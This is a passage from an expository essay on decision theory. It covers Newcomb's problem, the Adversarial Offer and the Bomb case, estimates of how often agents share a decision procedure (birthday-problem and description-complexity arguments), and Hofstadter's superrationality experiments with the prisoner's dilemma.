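A causal agent also has a prediction gap, but hers is the difference between the chance that the box would be full if she took one box and the chance that it would be full if she took both, counting only what her act could bring about. Suppose she suspects that someone will remove the million through a trapdoor if she reaches for both boxes. The trapdoor matters only if there is a million to remove, so her gap is the chance that the trapdoor works multiplied by the chance that the box is full, and she takes one box if the result is more than one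 in a thousand. Newcomb's problem has no trapdoor, so her gap is zero however good the predictor is, which is why Lewis would always take the thousand.

Schwarz thinks Lewis is right. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, he says the dominance argument for taking both boxes rests on the principle that nobody should choose an act she knows would leave her worse off than some alternative she can identify. He also describes an argument about a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise the agent to take both boxes. The agent already knows this, so she doesn't need such a friend.

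One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz gives the two-boxers' standard answer, that one-boxers do tend to end up richer, but not because they choose better. Wells develops this answer in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* by distinguishing people who do well because of their opportunities from those who do well because of their decisions. Most one-boxers face a full opaque box, while most two-boxers face an empty one. A two-boxer who gets $1,000 would have left with nothing if she had taken only the opaque box. Wells then constructs a different problem in which, he argues, evidential agents do worse and cannot blame their opportunities.

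Schwarz admits that in a world like ours, purely selfish people might do better over a lifetime if they followed functional decision theory. But he would get the same advantage by changing what an agent who follows causal decision theory cares about. Suppose two clones face a prisoner's dilemma, and each minds the other's years in prison as much as her own. If the other stays silent, silence means 2 years in total and confession means 10. If the other confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is never worse, so a causal agent can choose it without predicting what her clone will do. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises. Lewis thought it arose all the time, because he counted every prisoner's dilemma between sufficiently similar people as a Newcomb problem.

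A causal agent never loses money in Newcomb's problem. She expects the opaque box to be empty, so she wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play. The objection that she ends up poorer would be stronger if a predictor could persuade her to hand over money she could have kept.

### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) constructed such a case in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

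| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

In every row, at least one box contains money. The buyer's probabilities that box 1 is full and that box 2 is full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. A causal buyer cannot affect yesterday's prediction, so he values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it for $1, expecting to gain at least $0.50. But if he buys a box, there is a 75% chance that the seller expected him to and left it empty. The box is therefore worth a quarter of $3, or $0.75, and he loses $0.25 on average. He will agree with this figure once he has paid, whereas an evidential buyer takes it into account beforehand and buys nothing.

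In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy one and now expects, as an outsider would, to lose $0.25 on average by doing so, so he pays the $0.20. He is certain to lose money, though he could have kept all of it by refusing both offers.

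If the seller is right only 55% of the time instead of 75%, she can still profit by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least $0.05, but on average he loses about $0.055. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any accuracy above one half is enough if she chooses the amount carefully, so a causal agent who tries to ignore predictions can lose money to a predictor who is barely better than chance.

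One reply is that a causal buyer could make himself unpredictable by tossing a coin. If the seller expects him to buy a box but can't tell which, he gains $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a causal buyer never has a positive reason to toss the coin, since he does so only when the boxes seem equally good. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees a coin, so tossing it would lose him money and he would go back to choosing a box. They add that if the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

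Another reply is that people can reasonably judge the same choice differently at different times. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines her, a causal agent would pay to commit to taking one box, but afterwards she takes both. She can justify the change because she can no longer influence the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that in their case the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday.

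Other replies change the theory. Some causal theorists recommend only acts that would still look best to someone who knew she was going to choose them. None of the three options passes this test, because a buyer who knew he would buy box 1 would prefer box 2, and vice versa, while one who knew he would buy neither would prefer to buy either. If the seller predicted perfectly, Schwarz's principle would also forbid all three. Others propose following the plan one would have committed to earlier. This saves the $0.20 but doesn't prevent the average loss of $0.25 when the offer stands alone.

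In the paper's most promising repair, the buyer uses two sets of probabilities instead of one. Box 1 is probably empty in the first set and box 2 in the second, and he judges each purchase by the set that is worst for it. He then buys nothing, and would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So the Adversarial Offer is a strong objection to causal decision theory in its standard form, but doesn't show that everyone should take one box. Schwarz writes in *Why would you do that?* that no alleged counterexample to causal decision theory impresses him, but that he worries about how exactly to spell the theory out.

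### What the prediction depends on

A functional agent uses the same threshold of 0.001, but she calculates the gap differently. She compares how likely the predictor would be to expect one box if her decision function gave "one box" and if it gave "both". The gap may be large if the prediction is based on working out what the function gives. If the predictor relies only on a statistical pattern, the gap is zero, however accurate the predictions are.

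MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting people are of that kind. A predictor might know how the agent has acted before. Or she might paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will find the box hard to leave behind. In such cases a functional agent would presumably take both boxes, although the usual argument for taking one never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that functional theorists could simply accept this. MacAskill thinks they would then lose much of the reason for holding the theory.

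MacAskill's example of the Scots doesn't separate the two theories if the agent knows her nationality, since an evidential agent would then take both boxes as well. Separating them would require a sign that the predictor can see and the agent can't, such as a brain lesion that makes people take one box. In another of MacAskill's objections, a lesion like this also causes the money to be in the box by some purely physical route. A functional agent then takes both boxes, because nothing has modelled her reasoning. Now suppose instead that a person looks at the lesion and puts in the money if it shows that the agent will take one box. This person is making a prediction, so a functional theorist will presumably want the agent to take one box.

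MacAskill imagines a series of cases between these two, in which the person understands less and less of what she is doing, until she is only a link in a physical process. The functional agent must switch from taking one box to taking two somewhere in the series, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

A sudden switch isn't a problem in itself. An evidential agent also switches when the accuracy falls from 50.06% to 50.04%, but her two options are then worth almost the same, so a small error barely affects her expected payoff. A functional agent could switch just as smoothly if the gap in value between her options shrank gradually along the series. But in MacAskill's series the accuracy can stay the same while only the predictor's method changes, so functional theorists would have to specify how much of the gap disappears at each step. They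 have no account of this, for much the same reason that they cannot yet define when two systems run the same algorithm.

### Right, wrong and the bomb

In his notes to Carlsmith, Soares rejects the common view that Newcomb's problem can be dismissed because no real predictor is perfect. He says any version with an imperfect predictor can be split into a case where the predictor reasoned correctly and a case where she didn't. Causal, evidential and functional agents combine the cases in the same way, he says, so if they disagree about the whole problem, they must already disagree about the case of the perfect predictor. He calls this a theorem but admits he has only jotted down what looks like a proof.

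He gives the example of a predictor who has a 95% chance of reasoning correctly and otherwise makes errors that are equally likely to lead her to either answer. She is right 97.5% of the time, because half of her errors still lead to the right answer. Her prediction gap is 0.95, the same as her chance of reasoning correctly. For this kind of predictor, the threshold of 0.001 means that an evidential or functional agent should take one box if the chance that the predictor reasoned correctly about the agent is more than one in a thousand.

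Carlsmith pointed out that a predictor who tosses a coin is right half the time, so "correct" has to mean more than that the prediction came true. It matters whether the prediction would have been different if the agent were going to choose differently. Soares agreed, and also conceded that some unreliable predictors aren't equivalent to a mixture of a perfect predictor and a coin. His argument means that causal agents can't defend taking both boxes by saying that real predictors make mistakes. It doesn't show that these agents are wrong, because they take both boxes even when the predictor is perfect.

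In the Bomb case, which MacAskill devised against functional decision theory, the predictor fails only once in a trillion trillion times. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. The predictor, who died long ago, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor also left a note explaining that she expected the agent to take the right box. The agent is now the only person in the universe, so she will never face another prediction.

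MacAskill says that a functional agent takes the left box, because if her function gave "left", the simulation would almost certainly have gone left too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. If she thinks burning to death is as bad as losing $10 billion, then before she sees the boxes, always taking the left one is the better plan as long as the predictor fails less than once in 100 million times. This predictor fails far less often than that. But the agent can see the bomb, and MacAskill argues that someone who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result. Causal and evidential agents both do this and pay the $100.

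Soares discusses the same difficulty in the case of the driver in the desert, using a fare of $10,000. A passenger already in the city seems certain that refusing to pay would leave him $10,000 richer. Soares says that if the driver predicted correctly, the passenger can't both be in the city and refuse to pay, so he should compare paying with dying in the desert. Carlsmith asked why the passenger couldn't reason that, since he is already in the city, refusing would show that the driver had made a mistake. Soares replied that the passenger has no control over whether the driver was accurate, and that people who reason this way would die in the desert the next time they met a good predictor.

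This reply is more persuasive in the desert case than in the bomb case. Drivers leave the passenger behind if they foresee that he will refuse to pay, so being willing to pay saves his life. The agent facing the bomb will never meet another predictor, and if she takes the left box, hers will certainly be the one case in a trillion trillion in which following the plan is fatal.

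## How likely is it that two agents have the same procedure by chance?

Two agents can have the same decision procedure by chance, even when nobody has studied either of them. Estimating how often this happens requires fixing a set of situations, counting the options in each, deciding how likely each possible decision table is, and counting the agents who might match.

### Twenty questions

Suppose a bookseller has settled 20 yes-or-no questions about her shop, such as whether to take returns, whether to haggle and whether to hold a book without a deposit. Each question doubles the number of possible combinations of answers, so her decision table is one of 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible tables. If another bookseller settles each question by tossing a coin, every table is equally likely, and the chance that his matches hers is 1 in 1,048,576.

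That figure depends on how many answers each question allows. If each question had a third answer, such as "only for regular customers", there would be 3^20 tables, or about 3.5 billion. The figure depends even more on the number of situations. If a choice depends on five yes-or-no facts, there are about 4.3 billion possible tables. With 30 such facts, the number of possible tables has more than 323 million digits.

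Counting near matches also raises the odds. If agreement on 19 of the 20 questions is enough, 21 tables count as a match instead of one, and the chance rises to about 1 in 50,000. If 18 is enough, it is about 1 in 5,000. *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (Diaconis and Mosteller, 1989) lists treating nearly alike events as identical among the reasons coincidences are so common. But a near match may be useless to a predictor, because the two agents may differ on the question she wants answered.

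### Popular and unusual choices

On most questions, one answer is more popular among booksellers than the other, so their choices aren't like coin tosses. Suppose that on each question 80% of booksellers choose one answer and 20% choose the other. Two strangers agree on a question if both choose the popular answer (probability 0.64) or both choose the unpopular one (probability 0.04). They therefore agree on any one question with probability 0.68, and on all 20 with probability 0.68^20, which is about 0.00045, or 1 in 2,200. This makes a match almost 470 times as likely as it was with coin tosses.

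The chance of matching a *particular* bookseller depends on how many unusual choices she has made. If she always goes with the majority, the chance that a stranger matches her is 0.8^20, or about 0.012. Each unusual choice makes a match four times less likely, because 0.2 is a quarter of 0.8. If all of her choices are unusual, the chance is 0.2^20, or about 10^−14.

| Her unusual choices, out of 20 | Chance that one stranger matches her | Expected matches among 8 billion strangers |
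|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 87 | 92 million |
| 4 | 1 in 22,000 | 360,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 91 million | 88 |
| 20 | 1 in 95 trillion | 0.00008 |

The chance that two booksellers match is 1 in 2,200, averaged over all pairs. The most conventional booksellers raise this average because they often match each other. The average bookseller makes four unusual choices, and a stranger's chance of matching her is only a tenth as high.

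Two people can have a good chance of matching on a long list of choices if nearly everyone makes each choice the same way. If 99% of people choose the popular answer to each of 100 questions, someone who always goes with the majority can expect 37% of strangers to match her on all 100. Someone who settles only 20 questions by tossing a coin would have to meet about a million strangers, on average, to find a match.

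These calculations assume that a bookseller's answers to the questions are independent of each other. In practice, a bookseller who holds books without a deposit probably takes returns as well. If every bookseller were either trusting about everything or strict about everything, they would use only two tables, and two strangers would match on all 20 questions at least half the time.

### A particular agent or any pair

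Finding someone who matches a particular agent is much harder than finding any two agents who match each other. If all the booksellers toss coins, a particular bookseller needs about 727,000 others for an even chance that at least one has her table. But in a group of only about 1,200, there is an even chance that at least two have the same table, because 1,200 people form about 720,000 pairs and each pair could match.

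The chance that two agents in a group have the same procedure can be calculated as in the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. If there are *C* equally likely procedures, an even chance of a match requires about 1.177 times the square root of *C* agents. With 40 random yes-or-no choices, there are about 1.1 trillion possible procedures, so about 1.23 million agents are enough for an even chance that some pair matches. An even chance that a particular agent has a match requires about 760 billion other agents.

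A matching pair is easier to find when some answers are more popular than others. In his lecture *Coincidences, near misses and one-in-a-million chances* (Aldous, 2016), the probabilist David Aldous gives an approximate rule for the size of the group. It is a half plus 1.18 divided by the square root of the chance that two strangers match. That chance is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible tables. It was 0.00045 when 80% of booksellers chose each popular answer, which gives a group of about 56, compared with about 1,200 when everyone tosses coins.

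Not knowing which answers are popular is different from believing that all answers are equally popular. DasGupta's *The matching, birthday and the strong birthday problem* (2005) describes a version of the birthday problem in which nobody knows how birthdays are distributed and every distribution is initially equally likely. Only 17 people are then needed for an even chance of a shared birthday, because many of those distributions concentrate birthdays on fewer days. Similarly, an estimator who has no idea what booksellers do shouldn't assume that they behave like coins, because if one answer is more popular, they will agree more often, whichever answer it is.

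The same unevenness makes it harder for *everyone* to have a match. If all birthdays are equally likely, a group of 3,064 people has an even chance that every member shares a birthday with someone else in it. If the distribution is unknown, the group must have about 192,000 people, because a few days may be so rare that anyone born on them has no match. DasGupta also applies this kind of calculation to faces, dividing 14 physical features into a few types each to get 1.12 million combinations, close to the number of tables for 20 questions. If all combinations were equally likely, only about 6,300 of New York's 8 million people would have no look-alike in the city, but he calls that assumption unrealistic. If some combinations are much rarer, people with ordinary faces would have more look-alikes and people with rare ones might have none.

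Anyone who looks for matches after the fact will find more of them than these figures suggest. Aldous describes a journalist who asked whether one judge in Washington could have handled three important tobacco cases by chance. The court had the equivalent of 17.5 judges, so the chance that three given cases all go to the same judge is about 1 in 300. But the court had handled over 10,000 cases, and if 100 groups of three were similar enough to attract attention, the chance that at least one group went to a single judge is close to a third. With enough people and events, almost any outrageous coincidence becomes likely, which Diaconis and Mosteller call the law of truly large numbers.

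Suppose two booksellers agree on all 20 questions. If both tossed coins, they still have only an even chance of agreeing on the 21st. Neither bookseller's choice is evidence about the other's, so a predictor who used one to foresee the other would have a prediction gap of zero. But an observer who found such a pair would have good reason to doubt that they had tossed coins. Diaconis and Mosteller also include hidden causes among their explanations of coincidences, and agents who share a problem or an origin can match far more often than independent ones.

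### Short programs

Tossing coins fills in a table one entry at a time, but most procedures use one rule to produce many entries. For example, the bookseller's program "accept at least 4" determines the response to every possible offer. To allow for this, we can pick a program at random instead of a table, by tossing a coin for each bit of the program's text. Tables that short programs can produce will then come up much more often than other tables.

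The description complexity of a table, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. *K* is a property of the table, not of the program an agent uses, so padding that program with extra steps doesn't change *K*.

The probability that a random program produces a given table is closely related to *K*. The theory uses programming languages in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so the computer can tell where each program ends. If coin tosses determine the bits, the chance of getting a particular 12-bit program is 1 in 2^12, or 1 in 4,096. If the shortest program for a table has *K* bits, the table's total probability is at least 2^−*K*, because that program alone contributes this much. Longer programs may produce the same table and add to the total. The coding theorem, which the mathematician Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s, shows that the total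 is at most 2^−*K* multiplied by a constant that depends on the language but not on the table.

Suppose that in some language the shortest program that answers "yes" to all 20 questions is 12 bits long. A random program then produces that table of answers at least 256 times as often as coin tosses would. A table with no pattern needs about 20 bits for its answers and some more for the instruction to print them, so random programs produce it less often than coin tosses do. Most tables have no pattern. Only 1,023 texts are shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand can have a *K* below 10.

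The advantage of simple tables grows with the number of situations. A program that always answers "yes" needs only a few more bits to answer 1,000 questions than to answer 20, but the chance of getting "yes" on all 1,000 by tossing a coin is about 1 in 10^301. If agents resembled random programs, two of them might match over a thousand situations because both had the same simple rule. Adding more situations would then do little to make a match less likely.

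These probabilities depend on the choice of programming language. Changing the language changes *K* by at most the length of an interpreter, a program that runs programs written in the other language, and this limit is the same for every table. If *K* is a million bits and the interpreter is a thousand, *K* changes by at most about a tenth of a percent. But if *K* is 12 bits, the interpreter may be far longer than the program. The bookseller could even design a language in which a single bit stands for her 20 answers, however arbitrary they are, and a random program in that language would match her half the time.

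Even for a long program, a small relative change in *K* can change the probability enormously. Adding 1,000 bits to *K* divides 2^−*K* by 2^1000, whether *K* started at 2,000 or a million. The coding theorem is therefore more useful for ranking tables with very different complexities than for estimating the odds that two agents match.

No program can work out *K* for every table. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all possible tables, from the shortest up, and print the first whose *K* is more than a million bits. The second program could be much shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a table that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. Trying all the short programs one by one doesn't work either, because some of them run forever and no general method can identify all of those that do.

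The length of any program for a table is still an upper limit on the table's *K*. A bookseller who finds a short program for her table may therefore learn that it is simpler than she thought, and easier for random programs to match. But failing to find a short program does not show that none exists.

### Do real processes favour simple results?

The coding theorem concerns the outputs a computer produces when fed random bits. Actual agents, such as booksellers, are formed in other ways, so the theorem bears on them only if the processes that form them also favour simple results. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, looked for this tendency in several models from science and finance. They fed each model random inputs and estimated how often each output occurred. Because they couldn't compute *K*, they estimated each output's complexity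 by how much a standard compression method could shorten its description.

| Model | Random input | Output | Share of outputs that takes up half the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | A sequence of 55 bases | The pattern of bonds | Under 0.1% |
| A biological clock | 15 settings | A rising and falling concentration | 2% |
| Trading | Random price movements | When to buy and when to sell | 0.6% |
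| Plant growth | A short list of growth rules | A branching shape | 3% |

In all four models, the most frequent outputs were simple, and each complex output was rare. An output's probability was roughly at most 2^(−*aK* − *b*), where *K* is its estimated complexity and *a* and *b* depend on the model but not on the output. This kind of bias makes independent outputs much more likely to match. Half of all RNA sequences fold into fewer than a thousandth of the possible structures, so two random sequences fold alike at least 250 times as often as they would if all structures were equally likely.

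Neural networks are a closer analogy to decision procedures. A network that gives a yes-or-no answer for each combination of yes-or-no inputs has a decision table. Its parameters are the numbers that control how it processes the inputs, so they determine the table. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that random parameters should favour simple tables, because the instructions for building a network from a list of parameters and running it on every input are short, even if some of the tables it can produce are very complicated.

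Those short instructions matter because the bias towards simple outputs appears only when the process itself is simple. Dingle and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying random inputs by a 32 × 32 grid of numbers, each randomly chosen to be 1 or −1, and recording whether each resulting number was negative. Most inputs again led to a few outputs, but those outputs were no simpler than the others. The grid determined which outputs were common. The bias towards simple outputs appeared when the team used grids whose first row had a simple pattern and whose other rows were shifted copies of it. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) explains that a process of unlimited complexity could give any output any probability, so an output's complexity would not indicate how common it is.

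Dingle and colleagues also required that the process have many more inputs than outputs, many possible outputs, and outputs that aren't simply proportional to inputs. They excluded processes that use short rules to produce many random-looking results, such as the digits of π, because a compression method would wrongly class these results as complex. The bias was much less clear in RNA sequences of only about ten bases. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, researchers have yet to determine which systems show the bias.

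Even where the bias exists, a simple output may be rare. The coding theorem sets both a lower and an upper limit on an output's probability, but these everyday processes have only an upper limit, and many simple outputs fall far below it. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* finds that such outputs come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so the total probability of these outputs is limited. There may also be so many complex outputs that most random inputs produce one of them, even though each simple output is more likely than each complex one.

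It is hard to say whether people's decision tables would show the same bias. The process that turns someone's genes, upbringing and trade into habits is not simple, so common habits might be as intricate as the outputs of the random grid. For example, 80% of the members of a booksellers' guild might follow the same elaborate and arbitrary customs. Two members could easily match on those customs even if no short program produced them, because a match requires only that a table be popular, and simplicity is one possible reason for that.

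### Duplicates in a very large universe

The booksellers matched on 20 answers. A complete duplicate of an agent is vastly less probable, but one may exist somewhere if there are infinitely many places where it might. In *Parallel Universes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2003) estimates that the closest identical copy of any given person is about 10^(10^29) metres away. That number is a 1 followed by 10^29 zeros.

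Tegmark makes this kind of estimate for a duplicate of the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us. At temperatures up to 100 million degrees, quantum theory allows at most about 10^115 protons in this region, though it actually contains only about 10^80. He treats each of the 10^115 places for a proton as either occupied or empty, which gives 2^(10^115) possible arrangements, just as 20 yes-or-no questions gave 2^20 tables. If other regions of the same size are like independent random draws, one would have to search roughly that many to find a duplicate of ours.

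The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the distance to the duplicate, measured in radii of the observable universe, is about the cube root of the number of regions. Taking the cube root divides the exponent by three. When the exponent is about 10^115, that hardly changes the result, and using metres or light-years makes little difference either. Tegmark estimates the distance at about 10^(10^115) metres, or about 10^(10^91) metres for a duplicate of everything within 100 light-years of the Earth.

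*Many Worlds in Context* (2009) repeats the figure for one person as a crude estimate. Tegmark says the nearest copy is probably much closer, because planets form and species evolve by the same processes everywhere, and the observable universe alone probably has at least 10^20 habitable planets. His count treats all arrangements as equally likely, as coin tossing does for tables, but planet formation and evolution make some arrangements more common than others.

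The estimate assumes that space is infinite and that matter is distributed *ergodically*, meaning that different regions of one universe vary in the same way as a single region would across many universes with random beginnings. If both are true, anything that could have happened here did happen somewhere. As support, Tegmark cites measurements in which space looks flat and matter is spread evenly on the largest scales. But a finite universe could look just as flat if it were much larger than the part we can observe. If it were still much smaller than Tegmark's distances, there would be little reason to expect a copy.

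A copy at that distance could not help anyone predict the agent's behaviour. It would be far beyond the edge of the observable universe, which is only about 4 × 10^26 metres away, so no signal from it has reached us. If the expansion of space keeps accelerating, none ever will. Even a searcher who could travel anywhere instantly would need a complete description of the agent to recognize its copy, and could study that description instead of searching.

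Even if the searcher found a copy, she couldn't rely on it. The traveller in Leslie's symmetric universe could trust his double because its surroundings exactly mirrored his, but Tegmark's copies may have different surroundings, and their lives will typically begin to differ. Tegmark opens his paper with a reader who reads on while her copy puts the article down. He also argues that a person who knew the state of the entire cosmos couldn't work out her own future, because she couldn't tell which of the copies she was. She could only assign probabilities to what would happen to her. A predictor in Newcomb's problem would face the same difficulty. If the agent's choice depends on some trivial sight or sound, some copies with exactly its past will take one box and others will take both, and the predictor wouldn't know which of them the agent will match.

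## How much more often do agents decide alike when they share a problem or an origin?

Two booksellers who settle 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will agree on all of them about once in a million tries. Real booksellers are rarely so independent, because they deal with the same kinds of customers, use the same arithmetic, and in many cases learned the trade from the same few people. If one bookseller in ten follows a popular manual to the letter, two chosen at random will both follow it one time in a hundred, so they will match on all 20 questions about 10,000 times as often as coin tossers do. Software can be even more uniform, since a company can install the same program in every shop that buys it.

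A shared problem can be enough by itself to make agents decide alike, as it was for the two calculators of different design. All schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 correctly will write 39. Some choices may likewise have one answer that every careful thinker reaches.

### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a problem of this kind. For his 1983 *Scientific American* column, he wrote to 20 friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect). Each choice would be played against each of the other 19, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He told them not to consult anyone and to care only about their own winnings.

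Hofstadter hoped they would conclude that if reasoning alone settles the matter, it settles it the same way for everybody, so all 20 replies will match. The only possible results would then be $57 and $19, so anyone who prefers $57 should cooperate. He called people who reason like this *superrational*. They are rational, they assume the others are too, and they assume the others make the same assumption.

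Hofstadter used the division problem to answer the common objection that the argument sounds like magic, as though a player could change what others have already written. When a child corrects her answer from 49 to 39, she changes her mind about which answer is in everybody else's sealed envelopes, but she doesn't think her correction changed what they wrote.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. None of the cooperators Hofstadter quotes gave the reason he hoped for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to name him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

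Scott Buresh noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. He assumed that the others felt the same, predicted six or seven cooperators, and defected. His prediction was right. He had used his own mind as a model of the others' to predict how many would cooperate, without assuming that they would all choose alike. People with similar minds may be torn between the same two inclinations, and small differences can then lead them to choose differently.

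### One prize for twenty players

Agents can share a procedure and still make different choices. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, the Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to 20 rational people who cannot communicate. Each may send a telegram asking for the prize. If exactly one person does, that person gets the billion. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Players who all follow the same deterministic rule are sure to lose, because either all of them send a telegram or none does.

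Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a die and send a telegram with some probability *p*. The chance that exactly one player does so is 20*p*(1 − *p*)^19, which peaks at about 38% when *p* is 1/20. Each player's own chance of winning is then just under 2%. A player who rolls to stay silent may be tempted to send a telegram anyway, since she can't win otherwise. Hofstadter replies that if she does, she never really decided to follow the die. If the others share her procedure, they will ignore their dice too, and 20 telegrams will arrive.

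Hofstadter also ran a real lottery, with a prize of $1 million divided by the total number of entries. A reader could enter any number of times by writing that number on a postcard. Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 readers thought seriously about it. If each of them had rolled a 6,667-sided die and entered once only when a particular side came up, the prize would have averaged nearly $520,000. Instead, he received more than 2,000 replies, including 1,133 from readers who asked for a single entry and 14 from readers who asked for a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). The prize was too small to pay. Nobody can tell from the replies how many readers were superrational, because almost all superrational readers would have rolled the wrong side and sent nothing.

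### Must rational people agree?

Hofstadter's argument depends on the dilemma having only one rational answer. The logician Bob Wolf told him that it was a paradox with no rational solution, and then defected because defecting paid more. Hofstadter objected that this was inconsistent. But if Wolf was right that reasoning doesn't settle the question, the players will fall back on habit and temperament, which may differ.

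A causal agent, who would defect even against a twin, can agree that all rational players make the same choice and still hold that the choice is to defect. Hofstadter's argument therefore persuades only players who choose by comparing a world where everyone cooperates with one where everyone defects, as evidential and functional agents do.

The split among Hofstadter's friends also suggests that he should have established how similar they were before relying on their similarity. He later wished that his letter had stressed that all the players were rational, though 20 people given such a letter might still have disagreed about what rationality required. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), prefers to argue from similarity. He imagines near-copies, one of whom has lost a childhood memory or reads the letter in a different typeface. These differences,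 like the coloured hats on Carlsmith's imperfect twins, probably won't affect the choice. As the differences grow, the players' choices match less reliably, but one player's choice remains some evidence of another's. Oesterheld doesn't think that people on Earth are often similar enough for this to matter much.

He adds that someone who cooperates for superrational reasons learns nothing about people who reject those reasons, so cooperating with 19 people who make fun of superrationality would be pointless. A player called Dennis also cannot decide that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis wants to exempt himself because he wants more money, and a player called Dana has the same reason to exempt Dana, so reasoning this way is evidence that the others will defect.

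Similar players can also share their doubts. Wolf invented a game in which 20 people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player who thinks each of the other 19 will independently hold back with probability 0.99 expects $826 from holding back. If that probability falls to 0.88, she expects only $88 and should press. Hofstadter describes a player who suspects that one of the others may waver, notices that she is now wavering herself, and concludes that everyone probably is. He calls this "reverberant doubt" and thinks clever people would fall into it faster than slow ones.

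### How likely must a shared rule be?

A simple model estimates how much similarity is enough. Suppose that with probability *s* the other player uses the same decision fragment as the agent for this problem and therefore makes the same choice. Otherwise, the other player chooses independently of the agent and cooperates half the time.

If the agent cooperates, the other cooperates with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = (1 + *s*)/2. If the agent defects, the other cooperates with probability (1 − *s*)/2. The difference between these probabilities is *s*, so *s* serves as the prediction gap. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating yields an average of 1.5 + 1.5*s* and defecting yields 3 − 2*s*. Cooperating is better when *s* is more than 3/7, or about 43%. At that point the players make the same choice with probability 5/7, which is the threshold for twins.

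The result doesn't depend much on what unrelated players do. If they cooperate with probability *c*, the threshold for *s* is (1 + *c*)/(3 + *c*), which rises from a third when they never cooperate to a half when they always do. At the 30% rate among Hofstadter's friends, it is about 39%.

Mistakes have a larger effect. If two players with the same fragment choose differently one time in ten, perhaps because one misreads a number, the gap falls to 0.8*s* and the threshold for *s* rises from 43% to about 54%.

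### One's own choice as evidence

Without a device that measures similarity, an agent may have only her own inclination to go on. Suppose she considers every fraction of cooperators from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her own choice is then a sample of one. If she cooperates, the probability that the next person cooperates becomes 2/3, and if she defects, it becomes 1/3. This gap of 1/3 is less than the 3/7 needed to justify cooperating in Hofstadter's game. Her expected payoff is $2 if she cooperates and $2.33 if she defects, so an agent who knows nothing about other people isn't quite justified in cooperating.

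Learning what other people chose makes a player's own choice less informative about the rest. At one point in Hofstadter's account, five of the first seven friends had defected. If a player hears this, her own cooperation raises the chance that another person cooperates only from 30% to 40%, a gap of 0.1. If she could consult thousands of earlier replies, she would predict the others much more accurately, and the gap would be almost zero. Oesterheld makes the same point with a postal worker who reads the players' postcards and reliably tells each player what the rest have chosen. Once they know, they all have a reason to defect, and they all end up poorer than if they had stayed ignorant and cooperated.

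Psychologists have found a pattern in people's choices that fits this reasoning. Oesterheld reports experiments that go back to Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992). The experimenters told players what the other player had done in only some rounds of a prisoner's dilemma.

| What the player knows | Share who defect |
|---|---|
| The other defected | 97% |
| The other cooperated | 84% |
| Nothing | 63% |

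Players who would defect whatever they learned about the other player's choice have no causal reason to cooperate when they learn nothing. An evidential agent does have a reason, because her choice is evidence about what the other player did only until she finds out. Kindness wouldn't explain the pattern, since kind players should be most willing to cooperate when they know the other player has cooperated. But these percentages fit the usual explanation equally well, which is that people reason badly under uncertainty and don't work through the two cases separately.

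Oesterheld also cites a study by Fischer (2009) in which players cooperated more often in a single round if they thought their opponents would probably make the same choice. Fischer took this as a sign that people reason somewhat as Hofstadter wanted. Another possible explanation is that people decide to cooperate because they are trusting and then assume that others are like them. Oesterheld doubts that most people have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life.

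### Cooperation without contact

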